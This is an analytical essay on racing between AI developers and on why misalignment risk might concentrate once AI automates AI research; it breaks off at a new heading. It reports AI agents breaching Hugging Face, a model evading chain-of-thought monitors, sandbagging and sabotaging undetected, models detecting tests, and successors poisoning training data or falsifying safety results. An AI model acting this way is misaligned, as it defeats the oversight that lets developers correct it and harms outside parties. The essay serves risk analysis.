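# Racing during automated AI research compared with racing earlier in AI development

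## What is automated AI research, and what counts as racing before and during it?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems. Safety work takes time, so this competition gives them a reason to skip some of it. Some researchers think this haste would do most of its damage in one short period, when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. They think rushing today's product launches matters far less. If developers can be careful only some of the time, the question is when care matters most.

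Tom Davidson, who studies automated AI research at the non-profit Forethought Research, described a "crucial period" in which the most extreme risks emerge. He said in Transformer's article on the subject, *When AI starts writing itself*, that this is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". Whether he is right may depend on what "racing" means, because people use the word for several different things.

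### How developers make a model, and which steps AI can take over

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from that data. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't, and alternate this with tests until it meets their specifications. They then build the model into a usable system and deploy it within the company or to customers.

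Companies usually use a new AI model internally before they release it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available exclusively within the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the practice, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be deployed this way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that many safety policies concentrate on testing before public release, as car makers do with crash tests. That approach makes sense for a product whose main risk falls on the buyer, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that it is not an adequate framework for AI.

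*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and academia. It distinguishes the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering, but it was also used in other stages. Models filtered training data and graded answers, and one company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

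Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, make nearly the same distinction, between implementing experiments and selecting them. They expect implementation to be easier to automate, since code is easier to evaluate than a choice of experiment.

For this argument, automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of AI research, from coding to choosing experiments. Toner and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which is already happening. Leading companies report that AI systems do most of the coding, but that alone would not meet the narrower definition. The handoff is a further step, when people leave both building and safeguarding later AI systems to AI systems. It need not happen at the same time as automation, because a company could automate its research and still have people check the results.

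### Misalignment, takeover and the speed of research

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Similarly, call centre staff who are paid for short calls may hang up on difficult customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clearer example, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

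The outcome that worries people most is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot get back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the wider term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. To be dangerous in this way, a misaligned system would also need the ability to evade oversight, and enough access and permissions to use that ability. The report counts AI research among the sensitive settings where developers may deploy such systems.

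The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is five. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the parts that AI does not speed up, so it can be much smaller than the speedup in a single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI that made coding about a hundred times faster would give a multiplier of only about five, because experiments would still take time to run and someone would still have to decide what to try next.

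The multiplier also leaves out gains from buying more chips. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of the coming years, attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. On that accounting, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall AI progress about 25% faster, which is a noticeable but modest change.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. This loop is like a savings account whose interest rate rises as the balance grows, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. The paper concentrates on software because a company can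 put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. It is disputed whether the loop would keep accelerating or stall for lack of computing power or data.

The critical period begins when AI systems greatly speed up AI research and ends when people have either secured control over much more capable systems or lost it. Nobody knows how long it would last.

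### Four kinds of racing

Racing means giving up caution, time or safety work in order to stay ahead of a rival or to catch up with one. Speed by itself does not qualify. A company that finds a cheaper training method and keeps all its checks is moving faster without racing. When a company does race, it can do so in at least four ways:

1. It releases a model sooner, for instance by cutting short the final tests because a competitor has announced a launch.
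2. It trains a larger model sooner than it would have if it had no rival.
3. It gives its own staff, or its automated research systems, a new model to work with before it has checked how the model behaves.
4. It moves safety staff to other work, or takes computing power away from safety experiments.

Release cadence, the rate at which developers release new models, reflects only the first of these. It gets most of the attention because anyone can see it. The other three happen out of public view, and Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research uses or do not specify what companies must report about them.

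A company can slow its releases while speeding up its internal research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading developer withholds a model it considers dangerous while using it to triple the pace of its own algorithmic research. Someone counting product launches would think the company had become more careful. Davidson thinks real companies could have a growing incentive to do this, because once internal AI systems drive most research progress, a company may gain more from keeping its best model away from rivals than from selling it. Toner and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the gap between internal and public models.

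The researchers whom Transformer interviewed in 2025 mostly believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors pay for a visible technical edge and hiding one is expensive. If they were right, commercial pressure to release also has a benefit, because it lets outsiders see roughly what exists. Fewer releases could mean that companies are doing more safety testing or that they are keeping their most advanced models internal, and outsiders can't tell which from release dates alone.

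AI models can harm outsiders even when their developer uses them only internally. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because this happened during testing, it is not a clean example of a company skipping tests to get ahead. It does show that how a developer runs its models internally deserves as much scrutiny as when it sells them.

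Delaying the training of larger models can make progress more abrupt later. If a government bans bigger training runs for a year while chip deliveries continue, unused computing power piles up, and developers can make a sudden jump to larger models when the ban ends. This stockpile is usually called a compute overhang. The delay may or may not be worth the more abrupt jump.

### Companies, states and lead time

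*AI 2027* describes its leading American developer as caught in "twin arms races", one with other American companies and one with China. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while states also compete for security. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, a prospect that could tempt its rivals to strike first. The race between states is also harder to stop. A government can impose the same rule on every company within its borders, but no authority stands over the United States and China in the same way, so a slowdown between them would need an agreement and a way to check that both sides keep it. A company can be in both races at once, and its government may see a rule that eases the domestic race as helping the foreign rival.

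The leader in either race has some lead time, which is the number of months by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor. In *AI 2027* the other companies trail the leader by three to nine months. A developer with a six-month lead could, in principle, pause for five months to work on safety and still be ahead. Lead time matters because making a system safe usually takes extra time or money, or reduces performance. This burden is called the safety tax, and a developer with no lead falls behind when it takes it on.

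*Slowing AI*, an essay on what it calls "crunch time", observes that a leading company that uses up its lead now cannot use it later. How a slowdown affects that lead depends on its cause. A temporary ban on the largest training runs holds back the leaders and lets everyone else catch up, whereas a rise in the price of computing power slows all companies about equally and leaves the gaps unchanged.

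### A weak and a strong form of the thesis

The claim that racing is worst during automated research has a weak and a strong form, and people switch between them. The weak form is that a month of haste does more harm during automated research than a month of haste today. The strong form is that haste today hardly matters. Davidson's remark that automated research is the most important period for caution supports only the weak form, since other periods could also be important. *Slowing AI* also supports the weak form, but tentatively. It says that time near the end is, roughly speaking, more valuable because researchers will have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of which systems are dangerous, but that this depends on the goal and the size of the difference is unclear.

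Testing the weak form means finding out whether the danger of takeover rises steeply once AI does the research, and whether an extra month of safety work accomplishes more at that stage than it does now. The strong form also requires evidence that today's haste does little direct harm and leaves the later period mostly unaffected. Testing that last condition means finding out whether companies that hurry now reach the critical period with smaller leads, fewer safety staff or worse habits as a result.

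Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of haste in the critical period adds ten units of risk and a month of haste today adds one. The weak form is then true. Now suppose that each month of haste today also causes a fifth of a month of extra haste in the critical period. That indirectly adds two units of risk, double what the month adds directly. If haste in the critical period were a hundred times as bad as haste today, the same link would add twenty units. So the worse someone thinks haste in the critical period is compared with haste today, the more the strong form depends on that link being close to zero.

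Haste now could also reduce haste later, because a careful developer that hurries today might build up a lead and use it for safety work when it matters. *Slowing AI* notes the opposite pattern in government policy, where rules that slow dangerous AI now would mostly make similar rules more likely in the future.

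## Why would misalignment risk concentrate in the period of automated research?

The argument that misalignment risk would concentrate in this period has four premises. First, earlier AI systems are too weak to take control. Second, systems in this period help build their successors and can pass on their own goals or faults. Third, they produce more work than people can check. Fourth, mistakes become hard to undo. The argument needs all four premises, because a misaligned model that people can still inspect and switch off is mainly a problem for its developer.

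### Earlier systems are too weak to take control

To take control, an AI system would have to gain power and keep it, which a system about as capable as a person would struggle to do. If it copied itself to outside computers, it would need money and vast numbers of chips to keep up with the company it had left. If it stayed inside the company and tried to steer research, it would have to hide this from staff who were looking for signs of such behavior.

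This premise is weaker than it used to be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it hard to maintain that today's systems couldn't get out of a company's computers, though they have not been shown to be able to build a lasting position afterwards.

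An AI that escapes early could also take over later. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving, becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years. A mistake in the earlier period would then lead to a catastrophe in the later one.

### Later systems help to build their successors

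Before automated research, the damage from a misaligned model largely stops when its developer replaces it. Once models do the research, a misaligned one can affect its replacement. Clymer and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The model could plant goals in the synthetic data that developers use to train the next model. It could falsify the results of safety experiments or insert bugs that delay them. Some training methods also use one AI model to judge another's behaviour, and the judge could fail to report what it sees.

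*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models the process as a series of agents. Copies of each agent work with human researchers to align the next one and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate). If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the workforce that assesses the agent after it. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The plan only works if the first agent isn't scheming.

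Suppose the assessment of each new generation of AI has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing a scheming agent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%. Ordinary development would take years to produce ten generations, and people could improve their tests during that time, whereas automated research might produce them in months. The 5% would also rise after the first miss, because a scheming agent would then be helping with the next assessment.

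In the deliberate version of this premise, the AI system passes on its own goals, which would require a reliable method for setting a model's goals. Its human developers don't have one. The accidental version is easier to believe. In *AI 2027*, one generation of AI systems doing research more or less tries to align the next, but it fails for much the same reasons as the human staff did, including that it can't tell success from failure well enough.

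### People can check a shrinking share of the work

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calculates that they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute could read about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, the share those people could read falls to about one millionth after four years.

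A thousand tokens a second is fast even for very recent chips, but the estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion. If the agents produced a hundredth as much, the readers would still see only about 1% of it.

A better objection is that nobody needs to read everything. Banks use software to pick out suspicious card payments, so a person doesn't have to look at every one. AI monitors could do the same for research, but the company would have to trust them, and Lermen points out that building a trustworthy monitor is itself one of the goals of alignment research. People also tend to check less once the first few rounds of results have turned out fine, as researchers have documented in other kinds of automation.

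The most useful thing for a monitor to read is the chain of thought, the written steps in which many current models work through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also says that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

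OpenAI's results for Astra suggest the worry about fragility was justified. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning.

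In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra evaded mainly when testers told it to, so the evasion is evidence of what it can do but little evidence of what it tends to do. Still, a low number of flags is less reassuring when the model is better at avoiding them.

Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Lermen reports results Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. So a model may do well on a test partly because it detects the test.

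Design choices could make the reasoning still harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Lermen adds that automated researchers might adopt such methods themselves to gain efficiency. Oversight would then get worse partly because AI was doing the research.

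### Mistakes become hard to undo

A developer that finds a fault in a model today can return to an earlier version, retrain the model or stop using it. Lermen argues that developers may lose these options once a misaligned system is far more capable than people, because the system could misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

Clymer and colleagues describe a problem that could arise sooner. Agents could subtly compromise a company's development servers, much as the Stuxnet worm hid its code from Iranian scientists, and then use the computing power for unmonitored research. The servers would still be compromised if the company went back to an old model. Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to find and fix such problems.

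Developers can prepare for this, for example by keeping earlier models on computers that their agents can't reach and having people rebuild from those models. But they would have to notice the fault before the system was strong enough to interfere, so much depends on how well people can still check the work. Chan and colleagues also note that systems might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so generally. That would give people more time to respond.

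### A three-week check at a multiplier of 50

In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier eventually reaches about 50, so the leading company makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. If a company in this position stopped for three weeks to check a new model before putting it to work, it would forgo 150 weeks of ordinary progress, or nearly three years. If it were two months ahead of its nearest rival, its lead would amount to 100 months of ordinary progress, or more than eight years.

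These figures cover only algorithmic progress. Since the half of progress that comes from computing power doesn't speed up, overall progress is only about 25 times as fast as usual. The check then means forgoing about a year and a half of overall progress, and the lead is equivalent to a little over four years of it.

The check is more valuable at this speed because a company that skips it does much more research in the time the check would have taken. Skipping a three-week check today allows three weeks of research. At a multiplier of 50, it allows nearly three years' worth at today's pace, most of it done by a model that nobody checked.

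The temptation to skip it grows for the same reason. A manager who would accept a three-week delay may refuse one that holds up three years' worth of progress. But the company would still make that progress three weeks later, and without a rival, that delay would be its only loss.

When the leader has a rival, how much of its lead it loses during the check depends on how fast the rival is moving. The table below assumes that the leader has run at a multiplier of 50 throughout its two-month lead and stops all other research during the check.

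| Rival's multiplier | Ordinary progress the rival makes in three weeks | Share of the lead it closes | How long the leader could stop before the rival drew level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 weeks | 35% | 2 months |
| 25 | 75 weeks | 17% | 4 months |
| 10 | 30 weeks | 7% | 10 months |

A leader with a much slower rival loses little of its lead by running the check. If both have a multiplier of 50, the same check uses up about a third of the lead. At one point in *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer is two months behind with a multiplier of 10, while the American leader has a multiplier of 25. By the same arithmetic, the leader could stop for about five months before the Chinese developer caught up.

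This is probably too generous to the leader, because it holds the rival's multiplier fixed. As the rival catches up, it gets better AI researchers too, so its multiplier should rise unless it is short of chips. The rival might also steal the leader's model. Since most of this research would happen out of sight, the leader might not know the rival's multiplier. It could then assume the worst and skip a check it had time to run.

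How high the multiplier goes depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much progress additional research labour produces. At a multiplier of 2, a three-week check means forgoing only six weeks of ordinary progress, and the decision looks much like it does today.

### Why the safety tax could peak in the middle

When research is faster, each week spent checking delays more progress. The amount of safety work a system needs may also change as it becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Safety tax functions* (2024) proposes treating the safety tax as a function of capability. The tax is S(C) / C, where C is the total work that has gone into capability and S(C) is the total safety work needed to keep the technology safe at that level.

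Some safety problems stay solved. For example, fire-resistant materials also work in much larger buildings. Other problems keep growing, such as those in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Cotton-Barratt thinks a typical dangerous technology has problems of both kinds, so the safety tax rises to a peak and later settles at a lower level.

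With invented numbers, suppose that 100 units of capability work require 5 units of safety work, 1,000 require 400, and 10,000 require 1,000. The tax is 5% at first, then 40%, then 10%. Safety work keeps increasing throughout, but after the tax peaks, it grows proportionally more slowly than capability work.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. It is low before then because weaker systems have few ways to cause a catastrophe. It falls again later because people and earlier AI systems will have worked out much of the general theory of how to supervise minds smarter than their own.

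Uneven automation could make the peak higher. While people do all the research, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Once AI does the research, capability work might speed up long before safety work, because its results are easier to score. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but Lermen notes that there is no comparable measure of whether a system is free of deception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports this distinction. Automated researchers can reduce known alignment failures in another model, but new or rare failures often have no benchmark for them to work toward.

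The later fall in the tax is the least certain part of this account. It assumes that developers get past the peak safely and that the AI systems working on safety are honest in that work. A new kind of AI could also make the old methods useless. The peak might come some time after automated research begins, since AI could greatly speed up research before it became superintelligent, but with a multiplier of 50 that gap might be short.

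The tax might also be easier to pay if it falls on only a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (2026) proposes using expensive, very safe systems only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, fewer than 1% of the total. If a safe system costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 1% of tasks, the total bill rises by only 19%. This would give competing developers less reason to skip safety work. In automated research, however, it is hard to know which tasks belong in the 1%, because an agent could hide sabotage in routine code or in a large batch of training data.

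### Dangers that don't wait for automated research

A model's goals may come from training methods that developers chose long before AI ran the research. In *AI 2027* the models become misaligned because training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of subjects, can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. The fault could start even earlier, in pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that text about AI in the pre-training data can make models more or less aligned. In its tests, models choose between an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, the misaligned option is to make a successor loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators.

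Someone who thinks the risk is concentrated can accept all of this, because a fault may persist through a series of models for years and cause a catastrophe only when one of them is capable enough and controls the research. Even if the harm happens then, the best time to prevent it could be earlier, while people can still understand and retrain the models, especially if the whole chain of automated assessments depends on the first agent being trustworthy.

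Gradual disempowerment is a more basic challenge, because it could happen without a critical period. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power. These institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. US workers, for example, receive about 60% of national income and spend it on things they want. If AI replaced most workers, production could drift away from human needs. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

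Competition drives this process too. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that hands those decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems. The changes are hard to resist because they reinforce each other. For instance, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have protected those workers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. If they are right, rushing to deploy AI across the economy could be disastrous even if every developer took great care during automated research.

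Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would decline so steadily. He says such scenarios include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. He expects people who lose their work and influence to organise and fight back, as they have during earlier technological changes. This makes a steady decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the danger is concentrated in the period of automated research. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval, and that could happen before AI automates research.

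There are two better ways to defend the claim that misalignment risk concentrates in the period of automated research. The first is to limit the claim to takeovers by misaligned systems, since gradual disempowerment could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. This narrower claim gives no reason to neglect gradual disempowerment. The second is to argue that automated research would probably speed up gradual disempowerment as well, by producing systems that can replace people sooner and leaving less time to adapt.

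Misuse also comes earlier. A criminal can use a capable model to attack a hospital's computers whether or not the model is misaligned or AI has automated research. Astra's cybersecurity rating shows that this risk already exists. Defenders can use AI to respond to cyberattacks at a similar speed. Chan and colleagues think biological attacks could be harder to defend against, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

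Misuse is a different risk from misalignment, so it doesn't refute the claim that misalignment risk is concentrated in the period of automated research. But it is a reason for developers to be cautious earlier too, because the timing of releases directly affects the risk of misuse. A company that saved all its caution for automated research could release a dangerous model to the public years before that period began.

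## How sharp would the acceleration be, and has it begun?

Saving caution for the period of automated research works only if that period is short and people can tell when it has started. If AI speeds up research slightly more each year for twenty years, racing in any single month would not matter much more than racing in the others. How sharp the acceleration would be depends mainly on whether better AI systems add research capacity faster than new improvements become harder to find.

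### The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

Davidson gave a simple example in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and their ideas make it possible to run two copies of the researcher on the same chips. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but two researchers now share the work, so they finish in two months. Progress has sped up even though the second doubling took more effort than the first. If it had taken six papers, the pace would have stayed the same. If it had taken eight, the two researchers would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed down.

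Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a single number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades when r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. It continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Because computers have physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

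Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, then progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

The calculation uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

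dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more researchers or better ones, so the model assumes that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

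Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast.

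The table below applies their formula to other speeds and adds a second case with an invented λ of 1.11, which puts r just above the threshold.

| Pace of software progress compared with today | Months after full automation, r about 1.4 | Months after full automation, r about 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 34 |
| 5 times | 15 | 54 |
| 10 times | 17 | 60 |
| 50 times | 18.6 | 66 |

A small change in r turns a year and a half into five years. In both cases, though, most of that time passes at low speeds, and the jump from 10 to 50 takes at most six months. A constant r above 1 therefore gives a fairly distinct critical period even when the approach to it is slow.

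The end of the curve is also the least believable part. With r at 1.4, the formula gives infinite progress after 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at extreme speeds, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips have a limited speed. Economists have tested the equation on fields that grow by a few percent a year, far slower than doubling every few weeks.

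### How much weight the estimates of r can bear

The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade.

The average λ of 1.40 is also oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. One would expect less than a doubling, because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't split every problem between them. Rapid growth in computing power over the same years may partly explain the high value. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing so fast.

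Other errors could mean that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better fine-tuning and tools that let AI systems carry out longer tasks. The model also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In some fields, no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, so gains in capability could matter more than the model implies. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result in either direction.

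The calculation is probably too cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace and full automation would add a huge number of researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or at least two million if the estimate is ten times too high, while leading companies employ thousands. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, but the first such systems may cost more.

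So the historical data make a sharp acceleration plausible, but not certain enough to assume. They also cover only one of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider, diminishing returns. The other three are the need for data and for computing power to run experiments, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time.

### Experiments, stubborn tasks and long training runs

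Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to a tenfold speedup, though not a decisive one. AI researchers learn what works mostly by running experiments, and every experiment uses computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether this need for computing power would stop the loop. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of that work, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow.

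Suppose a test of a new training method is informative only if it is at least 1% of the size of a company's largest run. A company with a fixed stock of chips can then do about the same number of tests each month, however good its algorithms become, because better algorithms make the test and the full run more efficient by the same amount. Twenty million automated researchers could choose their experiments better, but they would have to share roughly as many as a few thousand people run today.

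Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow in this way. Researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale, and automated researchers might get better at it. Some improvements also need no large experiments. Davidson pointed out that better prompting, fine-tuning or tools can improve performance in a particular field as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes as much as a more than twentyfold increase would. It is unclear how long researchers could keep finding such gains on a fixed stock of chips.

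Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, however, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check much of AI research, while biology often needs slow and expensive real-world experiments. An acceleration could therefore be much sharper in AI research than in other fields.

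Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research could be at most ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, fast enough automation can in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But that model includes progress in hardware as well as software, and there are no good data on which research tasks will stay difficult.

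Training runs are the clearest example of a slow process, since the largest can last three months or more. Davidson replied that a company making very fast progress could accept a smaller gain sooner. If new algorithms offered a 10,000-fold improvement after three months of training, the company could train for one month and still get a 3,333-fold improvement. It could also keep improving the same model after pre-training. These options help when progress is already extremely fast, but they help less in reaching that speed.

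Davidson mentioned another bottleneck, which is people insisting on approving certain decisions, and he hoped that companies would keep it. A race would give them a reason to remove it, so competition between developers could make the acceleration sharper.

### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers expect no critical period. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which greatly changed the world, but over decades, as people adapted. On this view, AI that helps to build AI is another good tool, like the modern programming languages that replaced handwritten machine code. Those languages made programmers far more productive without causing runaway acceleration.

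Toner and colleagues set out two ways this could happen, both adapted from Kapoor. In the Amdahl's law version, AI automates coding and running experiments but not, for example, devising new research programmes, so people remain the bottleneck. In the "expanding pie" version, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. AI could automate nearly all the old tasks while researchers stay as busy as ever. Similarly, spreadsheets did away with most of accountants' arithmetic and left them with more analysis to do.

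People who expect a sharp acceleration reply that the remaining human work will not last. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues from recent results in mathematics, where AI systems have gone in about two years from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems. He concedes that these systems are much better at proving things than at asking new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a training recipe works and does not need a deep theory of why. Patience and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would then help a lot.

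This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI must first learn to have deep original ideas. It is a weaker answer to the expanding pie argument, because a company also has to decide which results to trust at full scale and which measures of success it cares about, and a computer can't check those decisions the way it checks a proof.

Toner and colleagues found that evidence might not settle the dispute in advance. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a limit to their general intelligence, and the other sees bad software tools that someone will soon fix. If models automate more tasks each month, one side sees the feedback loop speeding up, while the other thinks AI is using up the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and researchers can't tell whether there are bottlenecks they haven't reached yet.

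The two views are also closer than they sound. In the expanding pie version, research may go very fast while people stay central to it. That would still shorten the time available for safety work, but people would understand more of what was happening and have more chances to notice a misaligned system. How much of the work people still understand could matter more to the danger of misalignment than the speed of the research.

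### What the companies say about their own research

In late September, Naam (2026) used the sceptics' question as his title, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* Most of the evidence at the time came from the companies.

Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that, as of August, its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Patel notes that this figure was under 1% in February.

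That is a striking rise for six months, but the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, or doing extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. The 26% may also be the easiest part of the work.

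OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Chan and colleagues summarise this as a claim that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Patel adds that, by OpenAI's own figures, the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of internal AI use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This increase shows how much researchers want the help, but it is little evidence of how much more they discover.

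Other evidence suggests that these systems are still limited. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. An automated pipeline has produced ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review, but the review was for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than for the main programme.

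METR provides an outside measurement of AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and recording how often models succeed at them. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI systems would be completing projects that take skilled people several months. The trend may not carry over from these well-defined tasks to untidy research projects, where success is harder to define.

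### METR's assessment of Anthropic

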